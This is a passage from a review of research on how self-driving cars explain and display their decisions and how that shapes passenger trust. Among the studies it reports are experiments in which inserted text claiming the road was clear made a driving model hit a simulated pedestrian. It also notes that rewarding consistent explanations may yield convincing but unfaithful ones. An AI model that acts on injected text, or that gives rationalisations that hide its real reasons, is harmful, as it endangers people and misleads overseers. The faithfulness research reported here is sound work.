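A wrong reason alone accounted for most of the loss of confidence. Among messages that also misstated the action, confidence was a further 0.45 points lower if following the message would have caused an accident. People seem to have treated the messages as evidence about what the car might do next.

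The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The participants were young, with an average age of 23.6, and they watched the same clip with three explanations, which makes errors easy to notice. A passenger looking at a phone would miss many of them. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues, on AI outside driving, in which non-experts tended to overlook wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. A smaller user study, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), tested whether incorrect explanations would make more than 60% of people less comfortable. It could not establish that they would, though the result doesn't rule out an effect on a majority.

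People may also respond to an explanation that contains no information, such as "Stopping because the car needs to stop." Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which such *placebo explanations* had positive effects similar to those of real ones. If empty explanations reassure passengers, a rise in trust after an explanation doesn't show that they learned anything. To test for this, an experimenter needs one group that hears empty explanations and another that hears none. Neither Omeiza and colleagues nor Kaufman and colleagues included either group.

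More importantly, both studies kept the driving good throughout. They show that bad explanations can lower trust in a car that drives well, but they don't test whether a good explanation can hide a car's faults. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations did not restore trust when the system performed poorly, which is somewhat reassuring. But a fluent explanation is more likely to mislead passengers about a fault they haven't seen than about poor performance they notice. Testing this requires varying both the policy and the explanation in the same study.

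### When to speak, and how

Explanations seem to raise trust more if they come before the car acts. In 2019, University of Michigan researchers compared explanations given at different times to 32 people in a driving simulator. Thomas-Michigan's *Are you ready to trust a self-driving car?* reports that people trusted the car more when it explained an action beforehand, while explanations afterwards had little effect. The advance explanations did not significantly reduce anxiety or mental workload. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, every participant preferred to hear the explanation first.

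Passengers can check an advance message within seconds. If they hear "turning left" and the car turns left, they know that the message matched the action, but not that any reason given was the real one. An early message also gives a supervising driver time to object. But the message can describe only what the policy has already planned. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model that generates text with each trajectory, plans 6.4 seconds ahead, and speaking a sentence takes up part of that time.

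Passengers can find it disruptive when a car announces every event. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) had 41 people ride as passengers in a virtual-reality simulator while watching the road or using a phone. In one version, a voice described each of six events immediately. In the other, the researchers had decided in advance which messages to play at once, which to delay by 20 seconds and which to leave out. The selective version reduced perceived interruption from 3.71 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale, but it also reduced the perceived usefulness of the communication from 4.51 to 3.71. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.96 and 4.95.

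Those averages combine opposite reactions. People who already trusted automated vehicles tended to trust the selective version more, and people who didn't tended to trust it less (the correlation with initial trust was 0.72). One participant explained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". That is a good reason to want a message only if the message depends on what the car perceives. In this study, a script triggered a recording, which would have played the same way if the car had detected nothing.

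There is less evidence on whether explanations should be spoken or written. In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Avgousti gave 36 people either spoken or written explanations in virtual reality. The group that heard the explanations reported higher trust, but the difference was not statistically significant, and an experiment this small could easily have missed a real effect. Speech can reach someone who is looking elsewhere, but Hamid and colleagues cite studies in which in-car voice systems measurably distracted people. That distraction matters more for a supervising driver than for a robotaxi passenger.

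### How to test whether a text steers the car

Passengers cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness, but researchers with access to the driving model can test one part of it by changing the text and checking whether the trajectory changes. The clearest example is *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026).

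The researchers first run the model on a recorded scene and save its text and trajectory. Suppose the text is "Nudge left, because a stopped truck is blocking the right side". They swap "left" and "right", then have the model generate a new trajectory from the edited text and the same images. If the text influences the trajectory, the new trajectory should differ from the saved one.

It might also move just because the wording is different, so the researchers repeat the procedure with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning. The effect of changing the meaning is

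$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{original}}),$$

where $D$ is the average distance between two trajectories. If the edit moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change of meaning accounts for 0.6. Finally, the researchers blank out the camera images to see how far the trajectory moves when the model loses its view of the road. This gives a scale for judging whether 0.6 metres is a lot.

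The table shows the average results in metres for four models. The effect of a paraphrase has already been subtracted from the first three columns.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

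AutoVLA and ORION depend more on having some text than on what it means. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to meaning, but even there the largest effect was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. (ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes from the others.)

A policy can drive well even if the text has little effect on how the car moves. If the images plainly show a truck on the right, a good policy shouldn't follow a text instruction to go right. But when the text has little effect, it is a poor guide to why the car moved.

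These are research models that anyone can download. Outsiders cannot run the same test on the policies that Waymo and Tesla use on the road, because it requires replacing text inside the model.

### Matching is different from causing

A text can match the trajectory without influencing it, if both follow from the same images. In ORION, the best-documented case, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *VLADriveBench* that the text and the speed usually agreed. When the text called for acceleration at low speed, the model accelerated, or plausibly did, 96.5% of the time. But the words affected the driving regardless of their meaning. When the researchers inserted a text that had accompanied braking into a scene with an empty road, it shortened the distance the model planned to travel in three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect,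 at 0.43 metres, and replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened the distance by 0.85 metres.

Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its text and speed often disagreed, partly because the text still called for braking when the car was already moving very slowly. But inserting text about a car ahead made the model brake on an empty road, and it travelled 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. Text that called for acceleration had a smaller effect, also in the expected direction. Measuring only agreement would therefore have made ORION look like the more faithful model.

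Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text strong and Manalu and colleagues call it weak, but the two results are compatible. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator whose images were unlike the model's training data, which probably made the model rely more on text, and they acknowledge that their figures are upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues used real footage and compared the text's effect with that of losing the cameras entirely.

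A text that influences the driving can also cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb in the simulator, a situation in which Alpamayo 1.5 normally stopped every time, and repeatedly inserted a text that described the road as clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it did so in three of four. The model ignored the text when a stopped car was in the lane, apparently because the car was conspicuous enough. Developers who make explanations more faithful by strengthening the text's influence on the driving therefore also let errors in the text affect braking and steering.

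Other tests provide weaker evidence about whether a model's written reasons affect its driving. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with and without written reasoning and found little difference in planning, whereas removing information about the car's motion and route harmed planning much more. This comparison does not show whether a particular model uses the reasons it writes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, disturbed the sensor data for Alpamayo R1 in eight ways. When the explanation changed, the trajectory moved 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. But a severe disturbance could have changed the explanation and the trajectory independently.

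Good answers about a scene also don't imply good driving. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the ten driving models, accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with how well the models adjusted their trajectories to the same imagined changes, though a sample this small could have missed a moderate relationship.

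### When the text and the trajectory disagree

A mismatch can still be a useful warning, even if nobody knows whether the text is faithful. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, usually because the text described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the texts about keeping in lane, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 about changing lane and 3 of 10 about accelerating to overtake. The explanations were therefore poor for some manoeuvres that a passenger might particularly want explained.

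Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't match what the text described. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A monitor that flagged every mismatch would have caught seven of the nine unsafe plans, but it would also have raised 19 false alarms. The researchers chose the scenes for variety and one person labelled most of them, so the rates may not apply to ordinary driving. But the difference is large enough to justify developing such monitors.

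An AI judge can't always tell what manoeuvre a car is making from its trajectory alone, because the same path can be a lane change on a straight road and ordinary lane keeping on a bend. When Yu and colleagues also gave AI judges the position of the lanes, the judges' F1 scores rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

This problem casts doubt on one of Manalu and colleagues' results. They found that when Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 cases, on a different set of scenes. But a car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right will still end up to the right, so curves in the road may explain some of Alpamayo's apparent contradictions.

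Developers can also train a model to avoid mismatches. Foutter and colleagues had a person compare Alpamayo's texts on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the trajectories often improved while the text stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model to check five links, including whether the text fits the scene and whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre, and used its output as a reward. The resulting policy responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare changes in a scene.

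A faithful explanation must pass all five checks, but Foutter and colleagues show that passing them does not guarantee faithfulness. A model could choose its trajectory from the images alone and still write an explanation consistent with that trajectory. Rewarding consistency may even make the model better at this, and the passenger would then hear a more convincing explanation without learning more about why the car acted.

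## Displays of what the car sees and plans

A display can show a car's view of the road without words. If a cyclist is approaching a parked van, for example, the display can colour the cyclist to show that the car has detected something there, and draw an arrow round the van to show where the car predicts the cyclist will go. It can also draw a line on the road to show the car's planned path. The arrow can fade from blue to red where the prediction becomes less certain.

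Passengers can check much of what the display shows by looking outside. If it shows a cyclist with no colour, or with an arrow pointing the wrong way, anyone can see the mistake, even on a smooth ride. But, as with spoken reasons, the mistake is evidence about the driving policy only if the policy uses what the display shows.

Most of the experiments used *augmented reality*, in which graphics on the windscreen appear over the objects outside. None tested the screens of a driverless service open to the public, and most participants watched videos at home, so the results apply only indirectly to robotaxi passengers.

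### Colouring what the car has detected

In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) first showed 32 people five short simulated drives. One drive had no display. In two, a dashboard tablet modelled on the screens in Tesla and Mercedes cars coloured the objects the car had detected. In the other two, the colours appeared on the windscreen.

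Average trust was 4.29 without a display, about 4.6 with the tablets and 5.17 with the fuller windscreen version. The difference between that version and no display narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The tablet took more mental effort than the windscreen, probably because people had to match each shape on it to something on the road.

The simulation coloured every object perfectly, which no real system does. For a second experiment, the researchers ran a real detection network on phone footage of a busy German street and showed it to 41 new people, with and without the colours. The network's mistakes made the colours flicker, and the researchers kept the flicker as a sign of uncertainty. People rated their awareness of the situation higher with the colours (21.02 against 16.61), but their trust was about the same (3.32 against 3.31). One participant wrote that the display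 "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works".

Trust seemed to rise when detection was perfect and stay the same when it was visibly flawed, as calibrated trust would. But the two experiments used different people and streets. A proper test would show the same drive with good and bad detection.

The gain in awareness is also less certain than it looks, because people rated their own awareness. The first experiment did ask a question with a correct answer, which was that the car could detect objects up to 35 metres away. People's guesses averaged about 30 metres for moving objects and 35 for fixed ones, and did not differ significantly between the displays or between having a display and having none.

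The type of display may matter less than having one at all. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) compared four display concepts in a virtual reality study of 20 people. The concepts used augmented reality, a head-up display or light bands. All four raised trust and perceived safety, with hardly any significant differences between them. The study was too small to detect moderate differences, but displays, like empty explanations, may reassure people partly by being there.

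### Predictions and the planned path

Showing more of a self-driving car's reasoning can lower people's opinion of the car. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), 216 people watched a video of the same drive through a city centre. Each person saw one of eight versions, which covered every combination of showing or hiding detected objects, predictions and the planned path. In the versions with predictions, a circle above each pedestrian was dark blue if a network predicted that the person would cross, light blue if it predicted that they would not, and yellow if the prediction was uncertain.

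| Average rating | Shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect of predictions** | | |
| Mental load (1–20) | 12.40 | 9.89 |
| Visual clutter (1–7) | 4.16 | 2.53 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians (1–7) | 4.51 | 5.65 |
| Quality of steering (1–7) | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| **Effect of the planned path** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.11 | 3.54 |

The car steered identically in every version, so the display must have caused the lower steering rating. Colley and colleagues conclude that people who saw no display overtrusted the car. They thought it unlikely that these people's trust was already about right, because the participants were only moderately interested in self-driving cars and probably knew little about how the cars work.

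This conclusion is plausible for the predictions, because some were wrong and viewers who noticed had good reason to lower their opinion of the system. It is less convincing for the planned path, which the researchers drew by hand in video-editing software. Viewers could not have seen a planner's faults in it, so their trust may have fallen because of how the arrows looked. Nobody knows how well a car using these networks would have driven, so we cannot tell whether either trust score was too high.

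Two later experiments, reported in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023), gave different results. In the first, 280 people watched simulated drives, with 12 ways of drawing the paths and one version without any. The researchers found no significant effect on trust, perceived safety or mental load. For the second, they drove a sensor-equipped car by hand, then calculated what a real planner would have done and where a prediction network expected other vehicles to go. Among the 238 people who watched footage of this drive, showing the planned path raised trust, and showing the predicted paths of other vehicles raised perceived safety.

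Showing the planned path raised trust in one of these experiments, lowered it in another, and had no clear effect in a third, where it was part of a wider display. The opposite results in 2022 and 2023 may be due to the real planner, but the footage and graphics also differed.

Passengers can check whether the car follows its displayed path as quickly as they can check a spoken announcement, but a match doesn't show that the plan was good. If a car wrongly planned to pass a stopped school bus, the display would show a path past the bus, and the car would follow it exactly. The display is still valuable to a supervising driver, who may see the mistake in time to brake.

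### Uncertainty, and why lower trust can be better

In two experiments from 2013, showing drivers the car's uncertainty had opposite effects on their trust but changed their behaviour in the same direction. Colley and colleagues describe both experiments in their 2021 paper. When Beller and colleagues displayed a simple face-like symbol as the car reached the limits of what it could handle, drivers trusted the car more and had more time left before a collision when they took over. When Helldin and colleagues used bars to show how able the car was to keep driving, drivers trusted it less and took over sooner.

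Lower trust is better when the car really is close to its limits. A driver who sees that the car is struggling in snow ought to trust it less and get ready to take control. If the same driver trusts the car more on a clear road, the display has made the driver's trust more accurate in both situations, but averaging trust over the whole drive can hide this.

Suppose drivers rate their trust at 5 out of 7 in all weather without a display, and at 5.5 on clear roads and 2 in snow with one. If snow covers a tenth of the test route, the display raises average trust to 5.15. If snow covers half, the display lowers it to 3.75. Two teams could therefore report opposite effects on trust even though the display worked equally well in both studies. Such differences in test conditions might explain the results from 2013, but so might the use of a symbol in one display and bars in the other.

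Van der Bles and colleagues, cited in Colley and colleagues (2023), found that telling people about the limits of information made them less certain of it but only slightly less trusting. Developers may still worry that admitting uncertainty will drive customers away. Colley and colleagues (2022) thought manufacturers were unlikely to show customers displays that expose a system's weaknesses. They suggested putting videos of these displays online to teach the public what the technology can do, which would also counter exaggerated marketing.

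The best way to display uncertainty is still unsettled. The abstract of the 2023 paper states that colour conveys it best, but no design clearly outperformed the others in the experiment. Colley and colleagues chose a coloured line partly because earlier researchers had used one.

A more serious problem for learned policies is that a display can show only the uncertainty that the network registers. A partly recognised motorcyclist may flicker on the display, but one that the network fails to detect produces no flicker and no red line, so the passenger has to notice that a colour is missing. That might be possible on a windscreen, but on a tablet the passenger would have to compare the picture with the street.

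### A display tuned to raise ratings

Developers can let software adjust the display to each person. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, tested this online with 74 Americans over three days. The display had 16 settings. Seven each switched one type of information, such as detected objects or the car's path, on or off, and the other nine changed size or transparency.

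Some participants began with a design by experts or one they had made themselves, and a few saw no display. For the rest, software chose the design on the first day, using a method called multi-objective Bayesian optimisation. These participants watched a 33-second simulated drive 10 or 15 times and rated it each time for trust, perceived safety, mental load and several other qualities. The software used these ratings to estimate how the display's settings affected each quality, then picked settings for the next drive that looked likely to improve the ratings.

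After the first day, the researchers randomly split everyone who had a display into two groups. One group kept the same display design, while the software made one further adjustment a day to the other group's design. The table shows the averages for the group whose design kept changing.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
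| Mental load (1–20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The simulated car followed a fixed route, and no one tried to improve its driving. Perceived safety rose by 0.8 points because of either the display or how people felt about having it adjusted. Familiarity with the drive cannot explain the rise by itself, since perceived safety barely changed in the group whose display stayed the same.

Most of the gain in perceived safety had appeared by the second day, after a single extra adjustment. Colley and colleagues call this pattern "novelty-like" and make no claim about long-term use. People may also have liked being consulted. Those whose displays kept changing felt more strongly that the design was theirs (6.0 versus 3.8 out of 7), although only about 15 people were included in this result.

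The case for personalised displays is that people want different things from them and one design is unlikely to suit everybody. People who customise a display by hand can end up with graphics that overlap or are hard to see, and even experts misjudge these effects. The results partly support this case. Designs that the software developed from a random start scored higher on trust and perceived safety than the average of eight experts' designs, and the final designs varied considerably between people. A robotaxi passenger doesn't have to drive, so they benefit from a clearer and less tiring display, as long as it doesn't mislead them.

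The software's target does not include the accuracy of the display or how well the car drives. In the 2022 experiment, predictions lowered people's opinion of the car. Software optimized for high ratings might therefore learn to hide predictions, including wrong ones that would have given a passenger useful information, and this could raise trust in a dangerous car. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure actual safety or takeovers, and that the changes to the display could affect how people monitor the car.

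A better target would be the gap in trust between a good car and a bad one. Each person could watch two simulated cars, one with deliberately poor perception, and the software could search for the display settings that maximize that gap.

### Displays that respond to the driver's trust

Some researchers want displays to correct trust instead of raising it. Such a display needs to estimate each driver's trust during the drive, and drivers differ. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) had people supervise a simulated car online through ten intersections and rate their trust after each one. They identified a "confident" group, which started with more trust, lost it more slowly when the car braked late and hard, and had more trust during recovery than a "skeptical" group. Separate models for the two groups predicted trust better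 than one model for everybody. This is a good reason for a display to treat the groups differently, but the researchers did not test such a display.

*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) describes a display for supervised cars that uses augmented reality to draw boxes round pedestrians and other vehicles. Software controls when the boxes appear. It estimates trust from whether the driver takes over, and mental workload from where the driver looks. The researchers fitted their model to data from ten people, who each supervised eight simulated drives.

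To find the best times to show the boxes, the researchers gave the software 1 point for high trust in a reliable car or low trust in an unreliable one, and deducted 1 point for each mismatch. This is a much better target than high ratings because it rewards warranted distrust. But the researchers had not yet tested the resulting rules on drivers, so there is no direct evidence that the rules calibrate trust.

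The model predicts that the boxes keep trust high even when the car is unreliable, which counts as a failure in the scoring. Yet the software's rules switch the boxes on in exactly those cases. Akash and colleagues argue that the boxes help drivers make more informed decisions. That may be true, but the scoring doesn't measure how informed drivers' decisions are.

The experiment also defined reliability narrowly, by where the car stopped at intersections. The car counted as highly reliable if it stopped more than 15 metres before the line, and as unreliable if it stopped within 5 metres of the line or crossed it. A car can stop early every time and still fail to notice a pedestrian, so even if the display worked as intended, it would match people's trust only to how cautiously the car stops, which is a small part of how safely it drives.

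The best behavioural evidence for adaptive displays comes from a study with a simulated drone. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) asked people online to find potholes using the drone. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone judge the image or inspect it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, and an on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability.

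The researchers defined overtrust by two conditions:

$$P_{\text{trust}} > \hat{P}_{\text{man}} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}.$$

$P_{\text{auto}}$ and $P_{\text{man}}$ are the actual chances that the drone and the person are right. $P_{\text{trust}}$ and $\hat{P}_{\text{man}}$ are the person's estimates of those chances. The first condition holds when the person believes the drone is better, which the software assumed whenever someone chose the drone. If people repeatedly chose the drone in bad weather, the software showed or played a cue. The written cue was "This choice might not be a good idea."

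| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather | Correct, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The reliability indicator had little effect by itself. People who got no cue kept relying on the drone after it had become no better than chance. Those who got the written message switched to manual inspection far more often, and in bad weather the message was the only cue whose results differed significantly from those with no cue.

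Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the gain with the written message is probably real. In bad weather, people were right 86% of the time when they inspected by hand. At that rate, an increase in manual inspection from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from about 58% to 73%, which is close to what happened. The analysis included 116 people and excluded 78 who flew off course and ran out of time, so the results apply only to people who managed the controls.

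The message could appear only in bad weather, and it was always right. People may have learned to judge the drone better or simply obeyed the message. To find out, the researchers would have to send some false warnings and see whether people ignored them.

The method also requires a way to determine when a person would do better. Okamura and Yamada could do this because they set the drone's reliability themselves. Car developers could measure in advance how much worse a policy drives in heavy rain or low sun and have the car warn the driver in those conditions. The car would have to detect the conditions early enough, which the Teslas in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed did not do. Even then, it would not warn the driver about a fault that nobody has discovered yet.

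## Showing people examples of a policy's behaviour

A display shows only how the car is handling the street it is on. Someone deciding whether to ride in a car, or when to take over from it, also has to predict what it will do in situations they haven't met yet. Nobody can watch a policy in every situation, so several research teams show people what it does in a few and hope that they can predict what it will do in others.

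People seem to learn a policy's behaviour from examples by guessing the policy's goal. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) analysed 363 explanations from people learning robots' behaviour this way. The most common explanations referred to costs and trade-offs, as if the person were inferring the robot's goals. This is an efficient way to learn, but a learned policy may not have the goal that its behaviour suggests. Someone who sees a car stop for three people on crosswalks will probably conclude that it avoids pedestrians, when it may be responding to the painted stripes.

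### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people how a policy acts in *critical states*, the situations where its choice of action matters a lot. Most moments of a drive are not like this. On an empty highway, for example, a car can speed up a little, slow down a little or do nothing, and the trip will end the same way. A critical state arises when the car in front brakes hard and the car behind has to slow down.

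They define critical states in two ways. One uses the *action value* $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward the policy expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on. A state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average of all the possible actions $A$:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t.$$

The other definition uses the probability $p_a$ with which the policy picks each action. If it nearly always picks the same one, the *entropy* of its choice is low, and the state is critical:

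$$-\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a < t.$$

The threshold $t$ is set separately for each definition. The values and probabilities below are invented.

| | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate | Gap between best and average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 9.6 (30%) | 9.8 (30%) | 10 (40%) | 0.2 | 1.57 bits |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 8 (98%) | −10 (1%) | −13 (1%) | 13 | 0.16 bits |

With thresholds of 5 for the gap and 1 bit for the entropy, both definitions select the braking car and leave out the open road.

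Entropy is a good guide to which states are critical only if the policy acts randomly when little is at stake. Huang and colleagues' policies did, because their training rewarded randomness. A policy that imitates people gets no such reward. Human drivers almost always go straight on an empty, straight road, so a policy that copies them will too, and its low entropy will mark the road as critical even though little is at stake. The value gap avoids this problem, and Huang and colleagues found it more reliable even for their own policies. But a policy trained only by imitation has no action values, so its developer would have to train another network to estimate them.

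Both definitions identify what the policy treats as important, and the policy may be wrong. If it fails to detect the braking car, its three action values may look just like those for the open road, and the situation won't be listed as critical. Huang and colleagues want people to use such gaps as evidence. Their example is a car whose critical states include stopping at an empty crosswalk but not stopping for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. One person might refuse to ride in it, and another might ride but be ready to take over when someone steps into the road.

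### Wrong actions stand out, missing ones don't

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to mistakes in a set of critical states. They used Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to reach a ball, because it is obvious which moments matter. The researchers made up the sets themselves, so that each contained at most one kind of mistake. Each of the 72 participants saw either one of five sets or only the statement that the policy wins 95% of the time. Participants then decided whether they would take control in each of six situations, two of which were critical.

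People who saw the policy move the wrong way at a critical moment trusted it less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). Leaving out a critical moment or including an unimportant one did not lower trust compared with a correct set of examples. People who saw either of these sets took control slightly more often at the critical moments, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

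The missing state should have been a serious warning, because it implied that the policy hadn't learned to move up for a ball coming from above. Huang and colleagues suggest that people assumed the policy could do this anyway because Pong is simple. That assumption would be natural about a human player, who can hardly know how to move down for a ball without knowing how to move up.

Correct examples only partly reassured people. Almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in similar situations still chose to take control in the critical ones. Although an unnecessary takeover does no harm in Pong, it can be dangerous in a car at a tense moment.

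### Choosing between two driving policies

The main experiment used policies that Huang and colleagues had actually trained, in a simulator that shows a highway from above. The car could steer but not brake, and it had to pass slower traffic. Policy A was trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. To find examples, the researchers recorded 10,000 timesteps of each policy's driving and kept the 10% with the largest value gaps. They then sorted these into ten groups of similar situations and took the most critical timestep from each group.

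Sixty people took part, in three groups of 20. One group saw the ten critical states of each policy, another saw each policy in randomly chosen situations, and the third watched a minute of each policy's driving. Everyone then rated both policies and said how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

Testing trust requires a comparison like this one, with two policies and several ways of learning about them. Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from policy B than from policy A (p = 0.001). The size of that difference depended on which examples people had seen (p = 0.005 for the interaction). The evidence on stated trust pointed in the same direction but was much weaker (p = 0.1). People who had seen random situations rated the two policies about the same.

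The takeover result is probably real but less certain than p = 0.005 suggests. The test treated the 840 answers (60 people, seven situations, two policies) as nearly independent, but someone who distrusts policy B in one situation is likely to distrust it in the next. The trust question had only one answer per person for each policy, which may partly explain its weaker result.

Showing people critical states widened the gap between the policies, and it also made them less likely than the other two groups to take control from either policy. This extra reliance may be warranted for policy A, but policy B failed in some simple situations, so a supervising driver who relies on it more could fail to take over when necessary.

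### How much worse the worse policy was

Policy A crashed once per 700 timesteps on average and policy B once per 640, so B's crash rate was only 9% higher. Hardly anyone could have noticed this difference by watching. In 10,000 timesteps, A would crash about 14 times and B about 16, but in more than a third of such samples A would crash more often than B by chance.

A researcher who wants to tell these rates apart by counting crashes can calculate how much driving that takes. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each policy must drive

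$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(r_A + r_B)}{(r_A - r_B)^2}$$

timesteps, where $r_A = 1/700$ and $r_B = 1/640$. The answer is about 1.3 million timesteps each, in which A would crash roughly 1,900 times and B roughly 2,000. (This assumes that crashes happen independently.) Huang and colleagues don't report how many timesteps their averages come from, so the averages alone don't establish that A was safer.

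The averages may also understate the difference between the policies. Because the car couldn't brake, it often ended up in situations where no steering would have prevented a crash. If such crashes happened once per 800 timesteps under each policy, avoidable crashes would be 75% more frequent under B. Nobody counted the two kinds separately, so this is only an illustration.

Huang and colleagues instead call B worse because it failed in a few simple traffic situations that A handled. This is reasonable, since a policy that fails in easy situations has missed something basic about the task. But it is a judgement about competence and doesn't measure a difference in harm. B might make up for those failures by doing better in other situations, which would explain why the crash rates are so close.

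The nine situations in the questionnaire included two that B failed. People who had seen the critical states tended to want to take control from B in the other critical situations too. They seem to have learned that B was the weaker driver, but not exactly which situations it handled badly. Knowing which car is weaker is enough to choose which one to ride in, but a supervising driver also needs to know when to step in.

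Huang and colleagues suspect that if a policy performs well but its critical states make no sense, it would fail in situations unlike those it trained on, and so deserves less trust. If they are right, people could notice a fault from strange examples before it causes a crash, but their experiments didn't test this.

### Showing where two policies disagree

A *policy summary* is a short set of clips chosen to represent a policy's behaviour, such as a set of critical states. Summaries are less useful for comparing two good policies. Both will probably treat the same moments as important and do the right thing in them, so their summaries look alike even if the policies differ elsewhere.

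Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, choose clips by comparing two policies directly. One policy acts in a simulator while the program checks which action the other would take at each step. When the actions differ, the program runs each policy separately for a few steps and records where it ends up. It ranks these disagreements by the difference in value between the two end points, measuring value as the sum of both policies' estimates. A disagreement about whether to pass a car on the left or the right ranks low if both routes lead to the same place. People then see both policies on the screen at once as their paths separate.

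In a test with 74 people, those who saw where two policies disagreed were significantly better at identifying the stronger one than those who saw a separate summary of each. But the policies were playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, not driving cars. Some people who saw separate summaries rejected the best player because a single unrepresentative clip made it look indecisive.

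The researchers also tested the method on highway driving, asking 45 people which trait, such as keeping its distance, was stronger in each policy. People shown disagreements gave significantly more correct answers in one comparison. Amitai and Amir attribute most of this difference to one of the separate summaries, which happened to show the car only in the bottom lane. Neither highway policy was better than the other, so the evidence that this method helps people recognise better policies comes only from the frog experiment.

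### Judging an update

Owners of supervised cars face a similar comparison whenever the maker sends new software. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this comparison in a small grid world, where a character collects coloured balls and avoids lava. Participants corrected the character's moves over five rounds. After each round, the program switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections, and most participants chose between the old policy and the new one. The analysis included 280 people.

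One group watched the policies from before and after an update on the board where they had just given feedback. A second group watched them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When the update had made the policy worse overall, the second group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the first group (p = 0.0002). The first group was better at judging whether the policy had improved on the board where it had given feedback. Similarly, an owner who checks a car's update only on the drive to work may miss a new fault on other roads.

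People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, and those who saw the familiar board felt they better understood how their feedback had changed the policy. Asking owners whether a demonstration was helpful would therefore not show which kind led to better decisions.

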